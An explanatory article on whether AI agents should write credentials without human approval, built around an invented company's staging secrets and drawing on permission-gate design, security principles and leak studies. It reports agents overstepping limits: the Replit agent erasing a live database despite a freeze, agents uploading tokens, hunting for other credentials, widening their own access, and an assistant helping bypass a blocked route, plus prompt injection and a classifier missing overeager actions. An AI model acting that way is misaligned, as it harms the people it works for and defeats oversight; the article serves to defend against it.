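# When AI agents may write credentials without human approval

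## What happens when an agent writes a credential, and what automatic approval removes

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes four components: one or more language models that plan, a memory, a set of tools, and the outside environment the tools act on. Agents that build and run software regularly need credentials. A credential, or secret, is a value that gives access to whoever holds it, such as a password, an access token, a private key or an API key (the string one program presents to another to identify itself). Organisations commonly keep credentials in a secret store, a service that encrypts them and decides who may read or change each one. An entry is one named item in the store, or one named variable or file that holds a credential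 elsewhere.

A credential write is any action that creates, replaces or deletes a credential, or changes who may use it. Engineers have long automated such writes with fixed scripts, but an agent's model picks the tool and its arguments at run time, sometimes after reading material that strangers wrote. So a company has to decide whether a person must approve each write or whether someone may approve certain writes in advance.

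In an invented example, a company's secret store holds 400 entries, 45 of which have names beginning with `staging/`, the prefix for the test copy of its systems. Every working day, an agent has to replace three of the staging entries: `staging/payments/db-password`, `staging/payments/api-key` and `staging/mail/smtp-password` (which lets the staging systems send mail). At 20 working days a month, that makes 60 writes, and somebody has to stop and click "yes" up to 60 times.

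### One write, from the request to the running service

Suppose the agent is about to replace staging/payments/db-password. The request may come from an engineer or from a timer, and if a timer started the job, the software has nobody to ask. An unattended agent pauses for a prompt before a risky action only if whoever built the system programmed it to. *Authorization you build*, a set of UT Austin lecture slides, lists the belief that the agent will pause anyway as a common misunderstanding.

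The model then proposes a tool call. *Tools* (2026), part of the specification for Model Context Protocol, a public standard for connecting models to outside software, defines a call as a tool's name and a set of arguments. A client program passes the call to the server that offers the tool, and the result comes back the same way. Here the call might name a tool write_secret, with the argument "entry" set to staging/payments/db-password. If a second argument carries the new password, the password passes through the model and anything that logs the call. If the tool instead generates the password on the server, the call needs only the entry's name. To prevent a related leak, *Tools* also warns developers against copying passwords, keys and tokens into HTTP headers, where network equipment along the way can read them.

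The approval gate comes between the proposal and its execution. There the harness, the program around the model that runs its tool calls, allows the call, refuses it or holds it for a person. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, lets users write deny, ask and allow rules. The harness checks each call against them in that order and applies the first match, even if a later rule fits the call more closely. For developers who build their own agents, Anthropic passes any call that no rule resolves to a function the developer supplies, which can ask a person. In dontAsk mode, the harness skips that function and refuses the call.

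The harness enforces these rules however the model interprets its instructions. The UT Austin slides describe a July 2025 incident in which a coding agent on Replit erased a live database after its user had repeatedly ordered a code freeze. The freeze was only an instruction to the model, and a single credential gave access to both the development and live systems. The Model Context Protocol recommends that a person always be able to deny a call and that clients show the inputs first, but it does not mandate any particular form of interaction, so it does not ensure that an instruction like the freeze is enforced.

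A call that passes the gate runs under some identity, often a service account, and the secret store decides whether to allow the call based on that identity. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, point out that the user who asked, the actor that chose the action, the runtime that holds the login and the service that receives the request may all be different. They connect this to the old "confused deputy" problem, in which a go-between uses its own powers for someone who was never entitled to them. For example, an intern at the invented company who isn't allowed to change the payments password could still ask an agent whose account is allowed to change it.

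The store then makes its own check of whether the account may replace the entry. Under the protocol, servers must validate inputs, implement access controls and limit the rate of calls. A person reviewing the call can see what it proposes and some of the circumstances, whereas the store has only the account and a list of permissions to go on. Approval cannot give the account a permission it lacks, but if the account may write all 400 entries, the store will not stop a bad call that has been approved.

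After the store saves the new password, the staging database still has to accept it, and the payments service has to fetch it and log in again. A tool result without an error may mean only that the store saved something, not that payments can still reach its database. The UT Austin slides therefore call for a receipt that someone checks against the outside world, and do not count the agent's own report as evidence.

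### Four kinds of write and three places to make them

| Kind of write | What changes | How it could look at the invented company |
|---|---|---|
| Create | A new entry appears, often with a new way into some system | The agent adds a second API key for payments |
| Replace | The value changes, and everything that used the old one must switch | The three daily writes |
| Delete | The entry disappears, along with whatever access depended on it | The agent removes the mail password and staging mail stops |
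| Change who has access | The value stays the same, but other accounts may now read or write it | The agent lets a test program's account read the database password |

The last row is the easiest to underestimate. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder consider how to determine whether there is any way a user named O'Hara could access file X. Checking whether O'Hara has access now is not enough. One must also check whether O'Hara may change who has access, whether O'Hara may change who may make that change, and so on. An agent that may edit an entry's permissions therefore effectively has every permission on that entry that it can grant itself.

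Two writes of the same kind can also differ in seriousness. The UT Austin slides sort effects by consequence and reversibility. They put "rotate root key" in the strictest tier, alongside deleting data, where the default control is two people or an emergency procedure. A "staging object" is two tiers lower and requires only a notification and a stable identity. The three daily replacements plausibly belong in that milder tier as long as someone can restore the old value, but the same tool call would not belong there if it replaced the company's master key.

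Where an agent writes a credential determines which checks apply. A secret store checks the account and can keep a record. A local file such as .env, a plain-text list of names and values that a program reads when it starts, is protected only by the operating system's file permissions, and the harness may treat a change to it like any other file edit. In Claude Code, a "don't ask again" answer for a shell command can persist into future sessions, while approval of a file modification lapses when the session ends. When a shell command redirects its output into a file, Claude Code also checks the target against the file rules, so redirecting output to .env does not bypass them.

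The third place is deployment settings, the variables that a hosting platform or build pipeline passes to a program at launch. A wrong value there may go unnoticed until the next launch. A pipeline may also call the platform directly, without any tool call from a model. In that case, according to UT Austin's slides, no permission rule in the harness applies to the request.

### Why writing differs from reading

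Saltzer and Schroeder separated three kinds of security violation: unauthorised release of information, unauthorised modification, and unauthorised denial of use. Reading a credential risks the first, while writing one can cause the other two. They noted that modification "does not require that the intruder see the information he has changed". An agent that cannot read any secrets can still lock the payments service out of its database by writing a wrong value to the entry.

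Modifying credentials also determines who has access. If an outsider can choose the new database password, or add an account to the list allowed to read it, they gain access without stealing anything. Kim and colleagues make a similar distinction for agents in general, between retrieval tools that collect information and execution tools that change the environment, and they expect the security risk to grow as agents move from the first to the second.

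Reading a credential can also do harm. An engineer can sometimes undo a write by restoring the old value, but a read can't be undone. Yet Claude Code treats a built-in set of commands as read-only and generally runs them without a prompt, including cat, which prints a file's contents. Going by Anthropic's description, an agent could print a credentials file in its own project folder without a prompt unless someone had added a rule against it. Surapani and colleagues treat both low-risk reads and high-consequence writes as needing authorisation, which seems a sounder starting point for secrets.

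### Approving one call and approving in advance

When Claude Code asks for permission to run a command, the person can answer "Yes" or "Yes, and don't ask again". The first answer approves only that action. The second is a standing grant, which lets matching actions proceed without another question. It can save a rule that, for shell commands, applies to future sessions anywhere in the same repository.

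The UT Austin slides describe the narrowest form of approval, in which a person approves one exact action, identified by a digital fingerprint of its contents. The approval names the approver, expires after 15 minutes and works once. If any detail of the action changes in the meantime, the system rejects the approval and must prepare a new request. A standing grant deliberately gives up most of these safeguards. At the invented company, a single decision would allow 60 writes a month, or 720 a year, and whoever made it would see none of them beforehand.

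Automatic approval removes a person's judgment at the moment of action. Saltzer and Schroeder called the missing step a "prescript", a rule that someone must follow before access and that gives a person the chance to judge whether the access is needed. Someone approving a write as it happens can notice that a release is under way, or that the entry in the call is not one of the usual three, while someone who signed a standing grant beforehand cannot. Automated checks may take over some of this review. In Claude Code's auto mode, for instance, a classifier reviews actions in place of the user. The store's own check also remains.

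Two of Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 principles explain why security engineers distrust automatic approval. Complete mediation requires the system to check authority at every access. Saltzer and Schroeder wanted designers to look sceptically at any proposal to save effort by remembering the result of an earlier check, because that result can be out of date once authority changes. A standing grant carries the same risk. If the staging database later comes to hold real customer data, the grant will keep allowing writes to its password until somebody revises it. The other principle, separation of privilege, recommends two keys in different hands, so that no single accident or deception is enough. Human approval and a permission in the credential store act as two such keys. Automatic approval removes the first, so an outsider who can steer the model through prompt injection (text in material the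 agent reads that makes it follow the outsider's instructions) no longer has to deceive a person as well, at least for the entries that the grant covers.

How much a company loses by automating approval depends on how carefully its people were reviewing each request. They may give very little thought to the fiftieth identical prompt of the month, while someone drafting a grant can spend an afternoon on it and consult the payments team. Making the decision when the grant is drafted can therefore improve it, provided that the grant is narrow enough to judge. A grant for staging/* is hard to judge because it covers 45 entries without naming any of them.

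### Five conditions, and where the ideas come from

No single standard appears to state the test for a justified standing grant as one rule. It has five parts:

- Operational necessity: the task needs this write, by this agent, without waiting for a person.
- Least privilege: the identity under which the agent runs has only the access its task requires.
- Named entries: the grant lists, by its full name, every entry the agent may write.
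- Risk acceptance: someone with the authority to bear the risk that remains after safeguards has recorded a decision to bear it.
- No wildcards: no part of the grant covers entries by a pattern, so an entry that someone creates tomorrow stays outside it.

Least privilege has changed little since Saltzer and Schroeder proposed it. They wanted every program and every user to operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job", chiefly because this limits the damage from an accident or error. They added that it shortens the list of programs to audit when someone suspects misuse.

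The conditions on naming and wildcards are based on denial by default, which the same paper calls fail-safe defaults: "Base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion." Saltzer and Schroeder credited the idea to E. Glaser, who suggested it in 1965, and argued that it makes mistakes easier to detect. If the company forgets to list the mail password among the permitted entries, the agent's third write fails on the first morning and somebody corrects the list. If the company instead permits everything except a list of forbidden entries, and forgets one, nothing fails and the gap may stay open for years. Saltzer and Schroeder offered their principles as warnings rather than absolute rules, and took a violation as a reason to review the design carefully.

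IT service management, the discipline of running computer systems for an organisation, already has a form of approval in advance. The *ITILV3 Glossary* (2011), part of a widely used body of guidance called ITIL, defines a "standard change" as one that is pre-authorised, low in risk, relatively common, and follows a procedure or work instruction. Its first example is a password reset, which is a credential write. Such a change needs no formal request, though staff still log and track it. AXELOS's *ITIL 4 Foundation Glossary* (2020) keeps the pre-authorisation and low risk, drops the example, and adds that the change must be well understood and fully documented. ITIL is being revised again, with updated practice guides due in the second half of 2026, according to ITSM.tools' *ITIL (Version 5) Changes Explained*.

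Organisations apply the idea with varying strictness. ServiceNow's *Change types* (2026), the documentation for a commercial change-management product, also calls for repeatable steps and "a proven history of success" before a change may skip peer review and the advisory board. Virginia Tech's guide for IT staff extends pre-approval to "routine changes" of low to moderate risk, but requires staff to track every change.

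The precedent pre-approves a procedure, and a help-desk worker who resets a password follows steps that somebody wrote down and tested. An agent can decide its workflow as it goes, depending on the task and on what it reads, and Kim and colleagues single out this ability as a mark of agents. The three daily replacements look like good candidates because they are frequent, repetitive and confined to a rehearsal system, but to claim the same treatment, the company would have to hold the agent to the written procedure by some means other than asking it to comply. A newly installed agent also has no history of success, so under ServiceNow's criterion a person would still have to approve its writes for the first weeks.

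## Listing what can go wrong with each write

A pre-approved change should be low-risk, and the three daily replacements seem low-risk mostly because they are small and dull. To check this, someone at the invented company should list what a bad version of each write would do before anyone discusses permissions. Anyone who drafts the permission first will be tempted to list only the harms it prevents. The company can also use the list to judge later restrictions, since a restriction that prevents none of the listed harms only gets in the way.

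The entry for each harm also needs to include who would notice it, how soon, and whether restoring the old value would repair the damage. Restoring the old value fixes a bad write less often than one might expect.

### Five kinds of harm

The most familiar harm is a wrong value that stops a service. If the agent changes the staging database's password in the secret store but not in the database itself, or puts the mail password in the wrong entry, the payments service can't log in. The engineers who use staging will often notice within minutes. But if a service reads its password only at launch and keeps its connection open, it won't fail until it next restarts. With a replacement every working day, several more writes may have happened by then, and the previous value in the store may be wrong too.

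Restoring the old database password works only if the database still accepts it. If the agent changed the password in both the database and the stored credential, somebody has to change both back. If the provider has already cancelled an old API key, restoring it won't work, and the only fix is a new key.

A write can succeed and still let an outsider in. Suppose the agent sets a new database password on both sides and payments logs in without trouble, but the agent took the password from a support ticket. Whoever wrote the ticket knows the password and can use it if they can reach the database over the network. A guessable password has much the same effect. With an API key, the outsider could supply one from their own account with the same payment provider, and staging would start sending its test transactions there. Because nothing fails, nobody at the company has a reason to look, and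 the first sign may be an unfamiliar login in a record that few people read. Restoring the old value shuts the outsider out if that value is still secret, but a new random one is safer. Neither undoes what the outsider copied or changed in the meantime.

Sometimes the agent puts the right value in the right entry but also leaves a copy where others can read it, such as a log, a chat transcript or a file in a code repository. A stranger may find the copy before the company does. The security newsletter tl;dr sec describes an experiment in which Idan Ben Ari of Cybenari left fake Amazon Web Services keys in public places. Someone tried the keys on npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages, in less than a minute, those on GitHub, the largest host of public code, in about two minutes, and those on the text-sharing site Pastebin in about an hour.

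Owners react far more slowly. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked credentials, retested a set of leaked secrets that it had confirmed as working in 2022. More than 64% of them still worked in January 2026, according to its report *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026). GitGuardian says teams copy a credential into build systems, repositories and software images, and are then afraid that replacing it will break something. Yet replacement is the only real repair. Deleting the exposed file leaves the value in the repository's history and in other people's copies, and restoring the old value makes things worse if that is the one that leaked. The company's daily schedule helps because a leaked staging password stops working at the next replacement, at most a weekend away, as long as the old password is actually cancelled.

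An agent that can change permissions can widen its own access. It might give its account permission to read another entry, or edit the harness's rules so that a certain call no longer prompts anyone for approval. Again, every service keeps running, and the change may stay in place until someone reviews the permissions, if anyone does. Restoring the old permissions closes the gap but doesn't show what the agent did while it was open. If the agent could read the other 397 entries in the store, the company has to work out which ones it read or replace them all.

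The last harm is that a new key can leave lasting access behind. Replacing an API key usually means issuing a new key at the provider and then cancelling the old one. If the agent only issues the new key, staging runs normally and yesterday's key keeps working. After a month the company would have 20 surplus keys, and after a year 240, any of which would let its holder in. An agent could also add a key to a server's list of permitted logins, which gives access that has no entry in the store. Restoring the old value in the store changes which key staging uses but doesn't cancel any keys. Somebody has to find each surplus key in the system that issued it and revoke it there. People also leave old keys in place. GitGuardian found that 60.4% of the problems flagged among customers of its governance product were long-lived secrets overdue for replacement.

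The company is likely to notice only the outage. If it judges its agent by whether staging still works in the morning, it could record 60 successful writes a month while outsiders have the database password and 20 old keys remain active.

### Why an agent makes a bad write

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous. The most instructive for credentials is overeager behaviour, where the agent understands what the user wants and tries to help, but goes further than the user would have approved. Two of the cases Anthropic has published from its internal log of such misbehaviour concern credentials. In one, an agent uploaded an engineer's GitHub login token to an internal compute cluster. In the other, an agent hit a login error partway through a task and, without asking permission, began searching environment variables and configuration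 files for other API tokens it might use.

Neither case involved a write to a secret store. The search only read data, but the upload copied a credential to a new place, which is closer to the harms listed above. The same habit could easily lead to a worse write. If staging's mail login fails after a credential is replaced, an agent intent on finishing the job might create a second mail account with broader rights and store that account's password instead. Anthropic warns that overeager actions are hard to catch because they look like reasonable problem-solving, and its automated reviewer let through 17% of a small set of real overeager actions.

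In an honest mistake, the agent misjudges how far an action's effects reach. Anthropic's example is an agent that mistakes a shared resource for a test resource. At the invented company, staging and the live website might share an account with the mail provider, even though the entry's name includes "staging". Replacing the staging password would then stop customers' receipts. Another case from Anthropic's log involves no credential but shows how an agent can pick the wrong target. A user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name. A store with 400 entries probably contains many similar names.

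With prompt injection, an attacker can try to make a write go wrong on purpose. Microsoft (2026) reported that Claude Code's GitHub Action, which runs the agent inside automated build jobs, could expose those jobs' secrets when the agent processed untrusted content from GitHub. An attacker could also plant text to trigger a credential write instead of a leak, and would probably choose a different write from one an agent would make by mistake. Breaking staging's database login gains the attacker little and draws attention, whereas setting a password they know or adding a spare key gives them access for as long as everything appears normal.

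The remaining cause Anthropic lists is a misaligned model, meaning one that pursues a goal of its own. In its description of auto mode, Anthropic said that it tests every model it releases for misalignment but does not see it in practice. Wider access or a key that nobody knew about would help such a model pursue its goal. Auto mode's default rules block an agent from changing its own permission settings or planting login keys that give lasting access, whatever the motive.

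Anthropic argues that the defence in all four cases is to block the action, which simplifies the list. A company that finds misalignment far-fetched should still include "the agent widens its own access", because an overeager agent can do the same thing while trying to help.

### The secrets that "don't ask again" saved

All four causes concern what the model does, but in one of the best-documented leaks from a coding agent, the harness wrote the secrets to disk. When a user answers "Yes, and don't ask again", Claude Code saves a rule in `.claude/settings.local.json` that may contain the exact shell command. GitLab's *How to prevent leaks from Claude Code's 'Don't ask again' file* gives an example in which the command includes an access token, so the saved rule contains the token in plain text. iTnews' *"Don't ask again" in Anthropic's Claude Code leaks developer secrets* reports that Apiiro,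 an application security company, reproduced the behaviour with two of Anthropic's current models and concluded that it came from Claude Code rather than from either model.

In early November 2026 Apiiro searched public GitHub for copies of this file and found 104,185, of which 1,122 (about 1.1%) held at least one secret. Those files contained 1,379 distinct secrets, including 379 database passwords, 43 logins for public servers and 23 Amazon Web Services keys. Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners' secrets on GitHub* leads with a larger total, 2,539 secrets in 1,994 repositories. iTnews explains that this total also covers older versions of the file, a settings file that teams share on purpose, and saved chat transcripts, so the 2,539 secrets cannot all be blamed on developers who chose not to be asked again.

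Menow's *Claude Code* points out that Apiiro classed the credentials by format and context without trying them. One organisation Apiiro contacted confirmed that its key had been live. A separate count by GitGuardian gives a better idea of how many credentials worked. It covered everything developers had pushed to GitHub between January 2025 and 7 November 2026, including files they had since removed. Infobae's *El asistente de programación de Anthropic dejó contraseñas y claves* (2026) reports that GitGuardian found 31,088 distinct credentials, of which 5,343 worked when detected. Neither count shows how often a "don't ask again" answer stores a secret, because both cover only files that had been made public.

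Anthropic and GitGuardian disagree about how the secrets got there. Claude Code adds the file to a list of files that git, the version-control program, ignores. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, therefore argued that people must have created the exposed copies by hand and checked them in. But the list is stored on one developer's machine and isn't copied with the project, so it doesn't protect the file when a colleague copies the project to another computer. GitGuardian reviewed about 3,000 occurrences and found every secret inside a rule with the exact form that the permission prompt writes. Apiiro found that in 539 of 1,105 affected repositories, the commit (a saved set of changes) that altered the file listed Claude as a co-author. Cherny may be right about some of the copies, but this evidence makes it unlikely that people wrote most of them by hand.

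The episode also shows how slowly people notice a readable copy. Users had been reporting the problem since August 2025, more than a year before Apiiro's search. Apiiro ran two popular secret scanners, gitleaks and TruffleHog, over the 1,122 files, and both missed 215 of them. Scanners look for recognisable key formats, so they can miss a password typed into a command, which can look like any other word. Copies had also spread beyond GitHub. TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026) reports that the security firm Lakera scanned roughly 46,500 npm packages and found live credentials in 33 of these settings files. GitGuardian found one token in 559 versions of a single software image, and deleting the file from the original project would not have removed the token from any of them.

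Saving the standing grant was itself a credential write. The developers thought they were approving a command, but they also created a new file with a password in it. Among other remedies, Apiiro recommends approving patterns instead of literal commands, which keeps the secret out of the rule but also lets through commands that nobody has reviewed. It also suggests keeping secrets out of commands altogether, which avoids that problem. At the invented company, a tool that generates passwords on the server would do this, and a saved approval would then contain no usable credentials.

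### Whether agents leak more than people do

According to GitGuardian's annual report, commits that Claude Code co-authored in 2025 leaked secrets at a rate of 3.2%, compared with 1.5% for all public GitHub commits. GitGuardian identified these commits by a line in the commit message that names the tool as co-author. They made up 0.4% of the commits it scanned and 0.9% of the leaks.

That difference is real, but it doesn't show that the tool caused it. Commit size could also explain it. From April onward, Claude Code commits averaged about twice as many lines as the others, and longer commits have more chances to include a password by accident. By the end of the year, both the sizes and the leak rates had evened out. Claude Code's leak rate peaked at 31 secrets per 1,000 commits in August and fell to 13 in December, about the same as for human-only commits.

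The people and projects may have differed too. GitGuardian describes an influx of newcomers who build software with AI, often by connecting many outside services that each need a key. Such projects might leak more secrets whether a person or an AI wrote the code. Nobody assigned developers to use Claude Code or not, so the comparison can't separate the tool's effect from differences among its users. Developers also decide what to accept and publish, and GitGuardian warns in its summary against reading the gap as "a simple tool failure". Help Net Security's *29 million leaked secrets in 2025* offers a related explanation, that faster coding creates credentials faster than people decide where to keep them.

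However, some evidence suggests that the tool contributed to the earlier leaks. GitGuardian notes that the fall in leaks coincided with the release of a new Claude model in late September 2025, and suggests that the model or the workflow around it had improved. But the rate had peaked in August, so the fall seems to have begun before the release. The published figures are also inconsistent unless GitGuardian counted the yearly and monthly rates differently, since the yearly average of 32 per 1,000 exceeds the worst month's 31. The safest conclusion is that these commits leaked more often for much of 2025 but no longer did by December. The comparison covers only secrets left in code, not how often agents write wrong values to a store or create surplus keys.

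A case from NordLayer, a security vendor, shows how an agent can repeat one mistake for weeks. According to TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'*, a quality assurance engineer asked a coding assistant to review proposed software changes. The project's instructions pointed the assistant to an access token in a configuration file, which also held production passwords and logins for the company's personnel and business-intelligence systems. In ten sessions over three weeks, the assistant read the whole file and sent its contents to an outside AI service. In a fresh copy of the project without the file, it retrieved all of the computer's environment variables instead. At one point, the assistant acknowledged the leak and recommended replacing the credentials.

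The assistant in this case was reading credentials rather than writing them, and the case is an anecdote from NordLayer, which sells the monitoring product that found the problem. Still, the cause was ordinary. Someone had kept production passwords in the same file as the one token the assistant needed, and the assistant's instructions had it open that file every time. A daily write could likewise repeat an error 20 times a month for each entry.

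NordLayer's other case is closer to a credential write. An employee's assistant could not reach the company's internal documentation through the official connection. The employee asked whether a new API token would get around the block, and the assistant confirmed that it did. The employee may only have wanted convenience, but the token opened a route that the security team had not approved.

### The harms for the three staging entries

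GitGuardian observes that credentials for test systems often don't give access to anything critical. That may be true of all three entries, but the company has to check each one. The staging database might hold a copy of real customer records, and someone with a mail password might be able to send convincing messages from the company's own address. The table assumes the agent's account has enough access to cause each harm, because nobody has limited it yet.

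| Harm | `staging/payments/db-password` | `staging/payments/api-key` | `staging/mail/smtp-password` | First sign, and what repairs it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A wrong value stops a service | Payments cannot reach its test database | Test payments fail at the provider | Staging sends no mail | Errors within minutes or at the next restart. Restore the old value if the other system still accepts it; otherwise issue a new one. |
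| An outsider knows the value | The outsider reads or alters the test data | The outsider uses the company's test account, or receives its test transactions | The outsider sends mail as the company | Perhaps an unfamiliar login, perhaps nothing. Set a fresh value and check what the outsider did. |
| A copy remains where others can read it | The password sits in a log | The key sits in a saved approval rule | The password sits in a chat transcript | A scanner's alert or a stranger's login. Replace the value, since deleting the copy is not enough. |
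| The agent widens its own access | The agent can also read the live database's password | The agent can also replace the live payments key | The agent can also change who may read the mail password | A permissions review, if anyone holds one. Remove the extra access and check how the agent used it. |
| A new key leaves lasting access | A second database account stays open | Yesterday's key still works | A spare mail login stays open | Probably nothing for months. Find the key or account in the system that issued it and revoke it there. |

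## Deciding whether the agent must write without waiting for a person

Each of those harms begins with a write by the agent, so the surest protection is to avoid the write. To show operational necessity, the company has to show that it looked for a way to avoid it.

The company may not need the task at all. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), published by the Australian government's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) and five partner agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, suggests considering "a full spectrum of solutions for repetitive tasks". One option is to drop low-value processes, which may carry less risk than giving them to an agent. So somebody should ask why the company replaces three test credentials every working day. Suppose the reason is that outside testers work in staging, and the company wants any credential they pick up to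 stop working by the next working day.

The order of the following five questions matters. The early ones can show that the company doesn't need the credential, or that the agent doesn't need to write it, while the last is only about how long the write can wait. A company that starts with the last question may speed up a write it could have eliminated.

### Does the credential have to exist?

A stored password works for anyone who holds it. *Agent Authenticator* (2026), a proposal for how agents should log in, describes the credentials they usually get today as "ambient, exportable, broadly scoped bearer secrets". The main alternative is workload identity, in which the platform that runs a program confirms its identity. When a payments service starts, for example, the platform gives it a signed statement with its name and an expiry time, perhaps an hour away. The service presents this statement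 to the database instead of a password. The database verifies the signature with the platform's public key, checks the expiry time and looks up whether a service of that name may log in. The platform issues a new statement before the old one expires, so there is no password to replace.

A thief who copies the statement can still use it until it expires. *Agent Authenticator* would prevent this by keeping a private key inside hardware that signs each login but never releases the key. ASD's ACSC and its partners also prefer credentials that expire when the job is complete to static, long-lived ones. They want every agent to have an identity with its own keys or certificates.

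This arrangement works only if both the platform and the service receiving the login support it. The company can change its own database and payments service, but it can't make an outside mail provider trust its platform's signature. Someone also has to write a rule for which names may log in. If that rule admits "any program in staging", the company has removed the password but let in too many programs, so changes to the rule deserve as much care as a credential write.

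### Can the secret store replace the value itself?

The credential store can often change a database password itself, without a model. The company gives the store an administrative account on the database. On a schedule, the store generates a random password, uses the administrative account to set it in the database, saves it in the entry and tests it by logging in. To avoid an outage while the payments service still holds the old password, the company can keep two database accounts. While the service uses one, the store changes the password of the other and then points the entry to that account.

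Some stores can also issue short-lived logins on demand. When the payments service requests access, the store creates a new database account and deletes it after, say, an hour. A stolen login soon stops working, and because each running copy of the service has its own login, people can use the database's records to tell which copy leaked it.

With these methods, anyone who takes over the store's administrative account controls every login to that database. Engineers may also have to change any service that reads its password only at launch, so that it fetches the new value. If logins last an hour, an outage of the store soon locks out every service that needs a new one. The store also needs a connector for the other system. Connectors are common for popular databases but much less common for small mail providers.

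### Can a broker use the credential for the agent?

Agents sometimes save a credential only because they need to use it later. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which sets out a security design for agents in healthcare, reports an audit that found credentials in shell start-up files, in `.env` files and in configuration files that any user could read. Its remedy is a broker, a separate program on the same machine that holds the credentials. The agent sends its request to the broker, which adds the key, forwards the request to the outside service and returns the answer, so the agent has no key to save.

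Bhinder (2026), in *Never Give an AI Agent a Credential*, describes a variant at the blockchain-analysis company TRM Labs, where the agent's request carries a placeholder and the broker swaps in the real credential as the request goes out. The secrets and the existing system for replacing them stay in HashiCorp Vault, a widely used secret store. During testing, Bhinder replaced a secret in Vault and saw the new value reach the broker without the agent having to update anything.

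Small tests suggest that brokers work. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) tested one product in which agent code named a connector and completed an authenticated call without holding a reusable credential. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) built a broker in about 160 lines of Python that issues short-lived tokens, ensures that each handover can only narrow the permissions, and checks them without using a model. It blocked all four kinds of attack in the test, including token theft, and all four succeeded against the default setup. This result is encouraging but far from proof, because the broker is a prototype, the test covered only four kinds of attack, and the people who built the broker ran it.

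A broker also has weaknesses. An outsider who takes over the agent can't copy the key but can still send requests through the broker, so *Caging the Agents* limits the rate, destination and size of those requests. Bhinder warns that a bug could leak the key, insert the wrong one or let requests through when a check fails. An AI agent wrote TRM Labs' connection to Vault. Other agents reviewed the code and found, among other faults, that the broker never validated one of its own tokens at start-up, so a bad token would have failed silently later.

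A broker removes the need to save copies of credentials. Its main limit for credential writes is that somebody still has to replace a key that is due to change. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* leaves replacement, least privilege and human approval among the work still to do.

### Could a fixed script do the job?

Replacing an API key usually takes the same steps each time, from requesting the new key to cancelling the old one. If the provider offers an interface for this, a scheduled script can do it. The script won't respond to a failed login by creating a second account or follow instructions in a support ticket, as an agent might. A reviewer can read the script beforehand and know what it will do.

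Someone has to write and test the script, though, and repair it when the provider changes its interface. The script also needs an account with permissions, and a bug will recur every day until someone notices. For a job that runs every working day, a script is usually worth that work and risk.

An agent can be more useful when the job needs judgment, such as working out why a service rejected the new key. Even then, the company can leave the write to a fixed tool that follows the same steps each time, and let the agent decide when to call it. That call is still a credential write and needs someone's approval, either at the time or beforehand, but it leaves the agent much less room to improvise.

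### What fails if a person takes an hour to approve?

An acceptable answer must include the service that would stop or the deadline that would be missed, and who would be harmed. Having nobody awake at three in the morning isn't a sufficient reason if the job could run at ten. Avoiding annoying prompts isn't sufficient either, because it is only a convenience. ASD's ACSC and its partners want organisations to prioritise resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency until security practices for agents mature.

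A leaked live key makes a much stronger case for letting the agent write without waiting. Strangers may try the key almost at once, so an hour's delay could give a thief an hour of access. But cancelling the live payments key stops customers from paying until a new one works, and a mistaken cancellation would block payments for no reason. The write may therefore be urgent and still too dangerous to approve in advance. The company should also check how long approval would take, since an on-call engineer may answer in five minutes.

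### Applying the questions to staging

The company's answers depend on its suppliers and on how its staff work. The table gives one plausible set of answers, based on invented facts about both.

| Question | `staging/payments/db-password` | `staging/payments/api-key` | `staging/mail/smtp-password` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the credential have to exist? | Yes, this database accepts only passwords | Yes, the provider accepts only keys | Yes, the provider accepts only passwords |
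| Can the store replace it? | Yes, so the agent has no write to make | No, the store has no connector for this provider | No, the store has no connector for this provider |
| Can a broker remove the write? | | No, the key still has to change | No, the password still has to change |
| Could a script do the job? | | It could make the change but not choose a safe time | It could make the change but not choose a safe time |
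| What fails after an hour? | | The change could ruin a test run | The change could ruin a test run |

The database password comes off the list. That leaves two entries and 40 writes a month instead of 60.

The agent needs to write the other two credentials without waiting for a person because of timing. Test runs use both credentials, and changing either one partway through ruins the run. The teams announce their runs in a chat channel, in ordinary sentences that an agent can follow but a simple script can't. Free slots last about half an hour, and about half of them come after everyone has gone home. If the agent had to wait for a person, the company would miss roughly 20 of its 40 replacements a month, and the testers' old credentials would keep working for longer than the company intended.

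It isn't a strong case. If the teams entered their runs in a shared calendar, a script could find the free slots and the agent would have no reason to write anything. If the company has tried this and the teams keep forgetting, the need is real for now, but it should end as soon as the calendar works.

### The case against ever approving automatically

Some guidance would not let these two writes run unattended even after they passed all five questions. *Trust Levels for Coding Agents*, by Permit.io, which sells authorisation software, sorts agents' actions into five tiers by how far their damage could spread, how easily someone could undo them and how useful they would be to an attacker. Replacing secrets and opening secret stores are in the highest tier, alongside dropping databases and transferring money. Permit.io would deny such actions by default and allow them only through a documented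 emergency procedure. For incidents, it recommends a narrow, short-lived permission tied to the on-call engineer who activated it.

The tier seems too broad for a test system's mail password. Permit.io itself says each decision should consider the target environment and the sensitivity of the code repository, and this password differs greatly from a live payment key on both. Still, the company has good reason to refuse by default, because the most harmful credential writes often leave every service running, and it may not notice a bad one in time to withdraw the permission.

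Kiro's *Best practices*, part of the documentation for Amazon's coding agent, limits automatic approval to tools that are from trusted sources, are used often, have limited access and cannot write to sensitive systems. In its example, the two approved tools search and read documentation. A tool that writes to a secret store fails the last condition, however few entries it can change. That strictness makes sense for a setting that approves a whole tool by name. If a tool can write both the staging mail password and the live payments key, approving it allows both writes.

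CISA (2026), the United States' civilian cyber security agency, announced the six agencies' guidance on 1 May. The guidance is more graded than Permit.io's tiers. ASD's ACSC and its partners ask organisations to classify actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. They tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and to require a person's approval before any high-impact action. Their examples of actions where mistakes could have serious consequences include system resets and the deletion of critical records, but not changes to credentials.

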